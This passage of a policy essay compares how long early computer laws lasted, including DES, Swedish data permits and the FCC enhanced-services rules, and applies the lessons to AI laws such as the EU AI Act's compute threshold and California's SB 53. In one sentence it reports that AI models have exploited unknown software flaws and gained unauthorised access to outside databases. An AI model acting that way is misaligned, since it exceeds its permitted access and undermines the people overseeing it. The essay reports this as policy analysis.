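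| Data Encryption Standard (US), 1977 | No | No | Partly | Likely | Yes | Yes | None | Low | Yes | Low |
| Limit on automated decisions (France), 1978 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | For | Low | No | Low |
| OECD Privacy Guidelines, 1980 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | For | Low | No | Low |
| Basic and enhanced services (US), 1980 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes | None | Low | No | Mixed |
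| Software copyright (US), 1980 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | No | Yes | For | Low | No | Low |
| Voluntary review of cryptography papers (US), 1981 | No | No | No | Unlikely | Yes | No | None | Low | No | Low |
| Chip layout right (US), 1984 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unlikely | No | Yes | For | Low | No | Low |
| CoCom computer limits, 1984 | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Both | High | Yes | Mixed |
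| Protected computer market (Brazil), 1984 | No | No | No | Likely | Yes | Yes | Against | High | No | High |
| 180-day email rule (US), 1986 | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | Partly | None | Low | Yes | Low |

Seven of the sixteen measures have ended, though later measures kept at least part of the content of five of them. Of the eight still fully in force, only software copyright and the duty to give reasons for refusing credit still have their full effect. The fact that a measure is still law is therefore poor evidence that it matters.

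These measures don't seem to have ended unusually often. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited research on how often government programmes end. The risk was about 1% a year in a programme's first decade, and about 15% of programmes were gone within 20 years. At a steady 1% a year, about six of the sixteen measures would end within 45 years, close to the seven that did.

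### Why approval in advance failed

Central computer buying, Swedish permits, CoCom's limits and Brazil's import controls all required officials to decide case by case who could have or use a computer, so the work grew with every computer sold. All four were among the seven measures that ended, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because with six features to choose from, the chance that at least one would fit this well by luck could be as high as 12%.

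Comparing measures that pursued the same goal by different means gives better evidence, and *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) recommends such comparisons for studying how policies change politics. The early data protection laws come close to allowing this. Sweden used permits and Britain used a register, and both countries eventually abandoned these systems. West Germany required many firms to appoint their own data protection officers, which left much of the work to the firms, and the GDPR includes a version of that requirement. All three countries had supervisory authorities and similar aims, so the amount of work that each method gave the authority is a plausible reason for the different results.

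Having a standing body did not protect a measure from ending, since all seven measures that ended had one. A law that courts apply costs the government little to keep, whereas an agency's scheme needs staff and money every year, and its critics can try to cut them.

### Did the measures create their own defenders?

According to theories of policy feedback, a policy can last because it changes what people own, plan or believe. Pierson describes a strong form called lock-in, in which people respond to a policy with commitments that would be expensive to undo. He takes four conditions for it from the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies:

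- The option has high set-up costs, so people who have paid them want to stay with it.
- People get better at using it as they gain experience.
- Each user benefits when others choose the same option.
- People choose the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) met all four. Banks had paid for the equipment, and their programmers knew how it worked. Two banks could exchange encrypted payments only if they used the same cipher, so each wanted the one it expected the others to use. This lock-in kept DES in use even after a machine had broken it.

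Pierson adds that seeing what difference lock-in made requires a similar case without it, and he compares American and British pensions. In the United States, each generation of workers pays for its parents' retirement, so a switch to private savings would have made one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. President Reagan could not make the change. Britain's earnings-related pension was too new to create the same problem, and Margaret Thatcher privatized much of the system.

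The Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, can be compared with DES. Both were government security standards, but a computer's Orange Book rating did not have to match anyone else's, and few manufacturers invested in the highest ratings. The department replaced the Orange Book without much resistance. The comparison is rough because the Orange Book was also poorly suited to networks, which was a good reason to drop it.

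Brazil's protected computer market does not fit the theory, because it gave manufacturers a reason to invest yet still ended on schedule. Pierson allows for this kind of result, because a policy can also give its opponents a reason to organise. Brazilian firms that had to buy the expensive computers had political influence too.

Patashnik and Zelizer explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* why policy feedback often fails. A policy's benefits may be too small to create loyal supporters. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to help about a dozen distressed cities, but lawmakers made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the funding. No district received enough to give its representatives a reason to fight for the programme, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later. Policies are also at risk if they pass by a narrow margin or if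 their opponents keep their institutions.

The early privacy laws offered small benefits, and few people gain enough from correcting a file to join a lobby. Patashnik and Zelizer think such laws can still last if they change institutions or provide a living for the people who carry them out. European data protection fits this well because it supports both the authorities and the data protection officers inside organisations. The officers have a professional association, which publishes one of the standard counts of privacy laws. The US Privacy Act created no comparable authority.

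Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that reforms last when they destroy the arrangements they replace. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. The Computer Security Act of 1987, however, left NSA strong enough to delay or shape NIST's standards for years. Yet NIST kept its role, so a reform can last without removing its main rival if its supporters are prepared to wait for results.

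### Would strong interests have won anyway?

A law's durability may show only that its supporters were strong from the start. In *Persistent Unilateral Action*, Foster uses this idea to explain why statutes seem to last longer than presidential orders. Groups strong enough to get a statute from Congress can also defend it later, while weaker groups have to settle for an order and are still weak when a hostile president takes office. Statutes would therefore last longer even if orders were legally no easier to reverse.

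Foster turns this into a mathematical model with two interest groups and two successive governments. In his numerical illustration, a group needs a lead of more than 1.5 units of strength over its opponents to get a statute from an unfriendly Congress. Suppose its lead is only 1, so it gets an order instead. If the order leaves both sides' strength unchanged, the next government undoes it. But if the order adds half a unit to the group's strength and takes half a unit from its opponents, the lead grows to 2 and the policy survives. In this example, an order therefore lasts if

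initial lead + change in the lead caused by the order > 1.5

His main example is cannabis. The Obama administration told federal prosecutors to leave state-approved cannabis businesses mostly alone, and an industry grew up under that policy. When Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the policy in January 2018, a Republican senator from Colorado blocked 20 Justice Department nominations for three months, until the department promised not to interfere.

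The FCC's rules on enhanced services followed a similar path. The agency could have reversed them without Congress, and the small computer firms they helped were weaker than AT&T. But the firms multiplied, and in 1996 Congress wrote the distinction into law. The support the 1980 rules built was only part of the cause, because thousands of such firms already existed by then. President Reagan's 1984 directive giving NSA authority over civilian computer security created no comparable group of supporters, and it threatened banks' investment in the DES cipher when NSA tried to replace DES. Congress overrode the directive within four years.

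Software copyright also fits the selection argument, since software companies wanted it and courts would probably have granted it without the 1980 Act. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit fits poorly, because it has lasted 50 years even though lenders have a powerful lobby and rejected applicants have none. The selection argument may still explain how the duty passed, since the women's and civil rights movements were strong in the mid-1970s, but it is less clear that those movements have had to defend it since. Lenders have had little cause to fight the duty, because giving reasons takes little effort once a scoring system produces them automatically.

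The argument is easy to misuse, because anyone can infer from a law's survival that its backers were strong. A fair test needs a measure of their strength from before the vote. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that opinion polls at the time of passage do not very reliably predict a policy's future, and that support from interest groups usually matters more.

### What happens when nobody acts

Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation for why referendum measures survive is that people stop paying attention after the vote. The table is not a proper test of this because twelve of its sixteen measures drew little attention for most of their existence. The cases do suggest, however, that inattention preserves a policy only if the policy continues by default.

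The 180-day email rule continues by default because repealing it takes an Act of Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment was just as obscure, but it needed new funding every year and closed when Congress stopped providing it. The office's founding statute, which needs no funding, is still law. Brazil's market reserve had an end date, so its supporters would have had to win another vote to keep it. The Export Administration Act also had an end date, and after it expired in 2001, presidents had to use emergency powers to keep its rules in force.

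Congress repealed the Brooks Act, the procurement law behind central computer buying, even though it had run for 30 years with no expiry date and could have continued through inertia. The law was obscure to the public, but it could still annoy the federal agencies that had to deal with it whenever they wanted a large computer. A senator's report on failed projects gave Congress an occasion to act.

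Patashnik concludes from this that legislators who can't make every programme permanent should put short time limits on programmes with well-organised beneficiaries, such as dental care for the elderly, because these groups will demand renewal. They should give programmes with scattered or weak beneficiaries at least a decade. By this reasoning, privacy laws should not have expiry dates.

### Copying between countries

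A measure can also last because other countries adopt it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* distinguishes four ways in which one country's choice can affect another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. All four could apply to computer policy. The United States used coercion when it threatened tariffs to make Brazil protect foreign software. European parliaments set up technology assessment offices after seeing OTA at work, probably through a mixture of learning and emulation.

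Competition between countries helped spread privacy principles. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes a theory in which countries make business cheaper to attract investment and sell exports. That incentive alone would have led countries to compete to be data havens with weak privacy rules, but the OECD Guidelines and Convention 108 made it easier for countries with adequate rules to receive foreign data. Privacy principles are therefore a good example of diffusion, although governments had other reasons to adopt them.

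The right in chip layouts is the clearest exception. It is now law in most of the world, but few companies use it. Adoption by many countries can make a law hard to repeal without giving anyone a reason to rely on it. The US Privacy Act, by contrast, has lasted 52 years even though few countries copied its structure.

Similar laws also don't prove that one government copied another. *Transnational diffusion* notes a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence, meaning that one government's decision must have affected another's. The privacy committees of 1972 and 1973 read some of one another's work, but they were also responding to the same computer technology.

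### Principles, institutions, categories and numbers

Most of these measures combined several kinds of content, which aged at different rates. Numbers became outdated first. In general, principles spread furthest, institutions outlived the statutes that created them, and legal categories lasted but came to serve different people.

The OECD did not change its eight privacy principles when it revised its Guidelines in 2013. Principles last partly because they leave much open. A government can accept that organisations should limit new uses of data and still decide whether a new use needs consent. American, European and OECD texts differed on this under much the same principle. That flexibility makes it hard to say how much a surviving principle still restrains anyone.

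Hesse's commissioner and NIST both outlived statutes that had given them their work. When legislatures replace a law, they often assign the new one to the body that already has the staff and experience. OTA, which did not last, advised Congress but enforced nothing, so no company or agency depended on it to do business. Having a standing body does not seem to have helped a measure's content spread. Nine of the twelve measures with such a body were copied at least in part, as were three of the four without one.

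Categories become hard to change once they are in a statute, even if different people come to benefit from them. The FCC's 1980 distinction, for example, now helps the owners of the lines more than the small firms that once depended on those lines. The Privacy Act's "system of records" has also lasted.

Rules that set technical numbers have the worst record. CoCom's speed limits needed frequent revision, DES's 56-bit key lasted about two decades before a cheap machine could search it, and the 180-day rule lasted about as long before free email storage made it outdated. Putting an agency in charge helps only if the agency acts. The Bureau of Standards promised to review DES every five years, but users had no replacement ready when its key became too short.

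Not all numerical limits become outdated as computers improve. American lenders generally have 30 days to notify an applicant of a decision, and faster computers have not made that deadline unreasonable. The 180-day rule, however, depended on storage being expensive. Fixed money amounts lose value through inflation, which has cut the real value of the Privacy Act's $5,000 maximum fine by more than four-fifths since 1974. The GDPR sets its maximum fine at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so the limit rises as the company grows.

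### How far to trust the comparison

Sixteen cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. The four schemes that required advance approval also came from a period when computers were rare and expensive, and foreign pressure worked against two of them. Any of these factors could have helped end the schemes. Hesse's Act, the Swedish permits, the French rule and the OECD Guidelines also influenced one another or drew on the same debates, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated cases would.

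The choice of cases matters even more, because the table favours measures that people still remember and includes no bill that failed to pass. Research on policy feedback has the same weakness. Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that this research was "selecting on the dependent variable", meaning researchers studied cases where feedback had occurred. Pierson had already admitted in 1993 that nobody knew how common such effects were.

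The ratings are judgements made with knowledge of the outcome, and a scheme is easy to call burdensome after its government has abolished it for that reason. Half of the entries under "Made a difference" are "Unclear", and the attention column is not based on counts of news coverage. Foreign pressure and copying also overlap, because a treaty that supports a measure usually spreads it too.

A better study would start with every computer bill and regulation that one legislature and its agencies considered in a fixed period, such as 1965 to 1988, including those that failed. Researchers would rate each measure's features using documents written before its fate was known, ideally without knowing the outcome themselves. For each year, they would record whether the measure or some version of it was in force, and they would look separately for evidence that it changed what people did. To tell a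 60% survival rate from a 40% one with conventional statistical confidence, they would need about 100 measures in each group being compared.

Researchers could start with American state laws on computer crime. Many states passed one after Florida did in 1978, and they worded them differently. Researchers could compare broad statutes with narrow ones, and states that acted early with states where a similar bill failed. Counting prosecutions would also show whether a surviving statute was still in use.

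## How far do these lessons apply to governing AI?

The early computer measures are a fairly good guide to how legislators should draft AI laws and keep them up to date. They are a poor basis for predicting how long those laws will matter, because AI may change governments and companies far more than mainframes did. They also offer little help with preventing a catastrophe, since hardly any of them were meant to prevent one.

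### What the OECD and the Council of Europe reused

The OECD and the Council of Europe, which wrote the privacy texts of 1980 and 1981, have each written a text on AI. Like its Privacy Guidelines, the OECD's AI Principles, adopted in May 2019, are a recommendation that does not bind governments. The two OECD texts also share some content. The last of the five AI principles makes "AI actors", the people and organisations that build or run AI systems, accountable in much the same way as the Privacy Guidelines make data controllers accountable. The Guidelines let people challenge data about themselves, and the AI Principles similarly say that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge its output, with plain information about the logic behind it.

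The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Like Convention 108, it binds only the states that ratify it, needs five ratifications to take effect and is open to countries outside Europe. It is looser about companies than Convention 108, which covers both the public and private sectors. A state that joins the AI convention may apply the rules to private firms or address the risks from those firms in some other way.

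Privacy principles spread partly because governments that adopted them gained easier access to foreign data. Neither organisation attached a comparable reward to its AI texts, so a government loses little by ignoring them.

Much of the reuse reflects how the two organisations normally work, since the OECD issues recommendations on many subjects and the Council of Europe has written more than 200 treaties. The definition of an AI system is better evidence that later rules descend from earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system partly by its "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023 because a system can also pick up objectives that nobody stated. Both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use versions of the new wording, which will be harder to change there than in the OECD's recommendation. The OECD took four years to correct the kind of assumption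 that Congress has left in its hacking law for 40.

### Should governments act early?

People who want early action can argue that early choices persist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) regulates the developers of the most powerful models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that the first decisions about how to apply the law will shape California's management of AI risks for years. The best historical evidence that early choices persist is Freitas-Groff's finding that close referendum votes still mattered a century later. Another example is the FCC's 1980 distinction between basic and enhanced services, which courts still apply to broadband.

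But mistakes persist too, as the 180-day email rule did. Freitas-Groff also suspected that a first vote matters least where legislators can bargain and try again, which they can on most AI policy. Early on, it may therefore be more useful to work out a law's categories, and who can amend them, than to pass a law quickly.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Vermeer gives the example of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers. Engineers could once have chosen a design that might have made censorship harder, but few people were thinking about censorship then.

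Early computer policy supports both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Congress wrote the Brooks Act for a future of huge machines that never came, and banks kept using the Data Encryption Standard after a machine had broken it. Yet late action can work. The FCC struck down AT&T's equipment ban after decades, and the EU abolished the registration of data processing about 45 years after the first schemes began, when few people still had a reason to defend it. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse and to look hard for signs of error, rather than to seek better forecasts. SB 53 partly follows that advice, because its aim, as Ziosi describes it, is to produce evidence for later laws.

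A third group credits government restraint for the growth of computing and wants the same for AI. Its best-known member is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) traces American success to a 1997 policy paper in which the Clinton administration called for "minimal government involvement or intervention" in online commerce. In 2022 the US digital economy produced $2.6 trillion, or 10% of national output, and 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. Ira Magaziner, who helped write the 1997 paper, warned that any policy tied to one technology would be outdated before it was enacted, and the history of performance thresholds suggests he was nearly right.

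The main objection is that the freedom of computer firms depended on strict rules for AT&T, which owned most of the lines. Europe's slower start had a lot to do with expensive telephone calls, so it is weak evidence against European privacy law. The output figures measure how large the digital economy became, but not how much of it resulted from regulatory restraint. Still, the First Computer Inquiry left data processing unregulated, and it is hard to find any harm that this decision caused in the 1970s.

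The R Street Institute wants a ban on new AI licensing schemes and wants Congress to override conflicting state laws. What happened to Sweden's permits and Brazil's import controls offers some support for the licensing ban.

### What other historical comparisons conclude

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that no single model fits. If AI proves dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks an international agency like the one for nuclear energy might be suitable. If it poses little risk, private standards bodies could govern it, as they do the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers safety rules based on agreement among researchers, like those biologists adopted for genetic engineering.

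Frontier AI now fits both the first and third descriptions. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which is why governments control chip exports, but the finished model is a file that people can copy. Vermeer also wrote in 2024 that accounts of catastrophic AI risk were less detailed than accounts of nuclear risk. That judgement is now somewhat dated, because Ziosi reports that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, although those incidents were far from catastrophic.

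Historians dispute the popular account of genetic engineering as a triumph of self-regulation. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser point out that the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules, was only the start. The next year Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened to ban the research. A local review board held public meetings twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the rules evidently did not deter them.

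Aidinoff and Kaiser offer the polygraph, or lie detector, as a contrasting case. Courts had distrusted it since the 1920s, yet by the early 1980s American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors. Because the law came when testing was already widespread, the case is another exception to Collingridge's dilemma.

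The two historians conclude that self-policing is never enough, and the fate of NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers supports them. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives another example. Many companies joined a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. CSIS prefers the system in American aviation, where airlines send incident reports to a research organisation that circulates them without names. It also warns that courts never settled who is liable when software causes physical harm, so victims of AI will face the same uncertainty.

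In CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*, the internet governance scholar Jovan Kurbalija traces problems in digital and AI governance to choices made on 8 February 1996. That day, the activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments, and President Clinton signed the law containing Section 230, which stops courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Kurbalija argues that this immunity outlived the small firms it was meant to protect and now also shields AI companies.

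The second half of that claim is doubtful. Section 230 covers content that someone else provides, and its two sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect a chatbot's own output. But Kurbalija is right that the law has lasted despite enormous attention. CSIS suggests a reason: Democrats want to change it so that platforms remove more content, while Republicans want them to remove less. The law may therefore have survived because its opponents cannot agree on a replacement, rather than because the public lost interest.

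The R Street Institute sees American internet policy in the 1990s as vindicated, Vermeer sees it as close to a best case, and Kurbalija sees it as an original sin. They mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened under other rules, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

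The rule has been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

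A technical number is the feature with the worst record among the early measures. Suppose a developer trains a model on Nvidia H100 chips, which each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Reaching the threshold takes

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

or about $14 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost about $430,000 in ten years, which many universities could afford. Thirty-six people could not examine all the models that would then qualify.

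The AI Act does allow for this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new Act unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The threshold is also only a first test. A developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the group because of its number of users or its access to tools (European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)). CoCom's speed limits had no such alternatives. But American officials also had the power to raise their export limits in the 1990s, and they left them unchanged for almost four years.

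Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, a difficulty that the export limits did not face to the same degree. This is a reason to lower the compute threshold, even as cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. No single threshold can stay right for both, so the Commission will probably come to rely more on its power to designate individual models. That power will go out of date more slowly than a threshold, but using it requires case-by-case work.

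The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are in a weaker position. They depend on technical standards that Europe's standards bodies failed to finish by the original deadline of April 2025 or the revised one of August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps updated. A 2026 amendment therefore postponed the rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Orange Book's evaluations of secure computers had similar trouble keeping up with the market.

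### California's frontier AI law

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as in a Biden executive order that President Trump rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These duties took effect in January 2026.

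Several features resemble earlier measures that lasted. Nobody needs a permit to train or release a model, and companies do most of the work themselves, as they do under the German rule on data protection officers. Other legislatures have copied the approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

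California's arrangements for updating its law are weaker than the EU's. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general do so directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators knew the definitions would become outdated. The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The annual review at least makes legislators less likely to forget the problem, as Congress largely did with old email.

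Fixed sums will also become outdated. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would lose half its real value in about 24 years at 3% inflation, and it is already small for the companies concerned. Under the EU's rule, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion.

Ozer's criticism of the 1973 privacy principles could also be made of SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company could comply fully by candidly describing a poor plan. Ziosi responds that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject. The privacy committee's members might have said the same of their principles in 1973, but Congress has still not passed a general privacy law for business.

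Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft in June 2026 that would do so for three years. As of late September, Congress was unlikely to pass any significant AI law before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A three-year limit would favour the states in the long run, because their laws would take effect again unless Congress acted, but three years is a long time for a frontier AI law to be suspended.

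### Where the old cases stop being a guide

AI is changing quickly even by the standards of computing. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* notes that the spindles of the Industrial Revolution took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave governments time to adapt. The essay also said that human-like AI was not arriving at an alarming pace, but that claim is now out of date. Early computer law often relied on judges to correct it, which was slow. The Supreme Court took 35 years to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Europe's highest court took even longer to interpret what is now GDPR Article 22. A rule about frontier models could become irrelevant before its first appeal. This strengthens the case for rules that an agency can amend over broad wording left to the courts.

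Concentration sets AI apart less than one might expect, since IBM and AT&T dominated early computing too, but it does weaken one lesson. Schemes that required advance approval failed as the number of computers grew, whereas only a few companies can train frontier models. The US Food and Drug Administration has had to approve new drugs before sale since 1962, and it copes partly because it approves only about 50 a year. A licence for frontier models might last if the number of applicants stayed that low. The cost arithmetic above suggests that the number would grow unless somebody kept raising the licensing threshold. A small group of rich companies can also lobby more effectively than the owners of Swedish membership lists could.

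The possibility of catastrophe matters more. Most of the early measures could fail often and still do some good. If a lender breaks the rules on credit refusals, the applicant can complain, and the regulator can fine the lender and clarify the rule. Collingridge's advice to make reversible choices depends on learning from such failures, which comes too late if the first serious error kills many people. For such risks, nuclear safety and genetic engineering are better precedents than data protection. Vermeer doubts that a pause on AI research could hold without agreement about the danger, and thinks a shocking incident might produce that agreement. Laws passed in response may be strict, but they will have been written in a hurry.

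AI may also make the institutions that apply these laws obsolete. Ziosi warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Estimates of how long policies last assume that legislatures, courts and companies will go on working roughly as they do now. Even a small yearly chance that they won't makes a large difference. Take a policy whose effect fades by a constant 1.4% a year, which gives a half-life of about 50 years, and add a yearly chance *h* of an upheaval that makes the policy irrelevant:

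average duration = 1 ÷ (0.014 + *h*)

The average falls from about 72 years to about 23 if *h* is 3%, and to about 9 if *h* is 10%. Someone who expects drastic change soon should therefore value an AI law mostly for what it does in its first decade, including any effect it has on how that change unfolds.

Early AI rules could have a large influence. If a few organisations come to control extremely capable AI, the rules in force then may help determine which organisations do and whom they answer to. Those organisations might then be able to keep the rules in place far more firmly than AT&T or IBM could.
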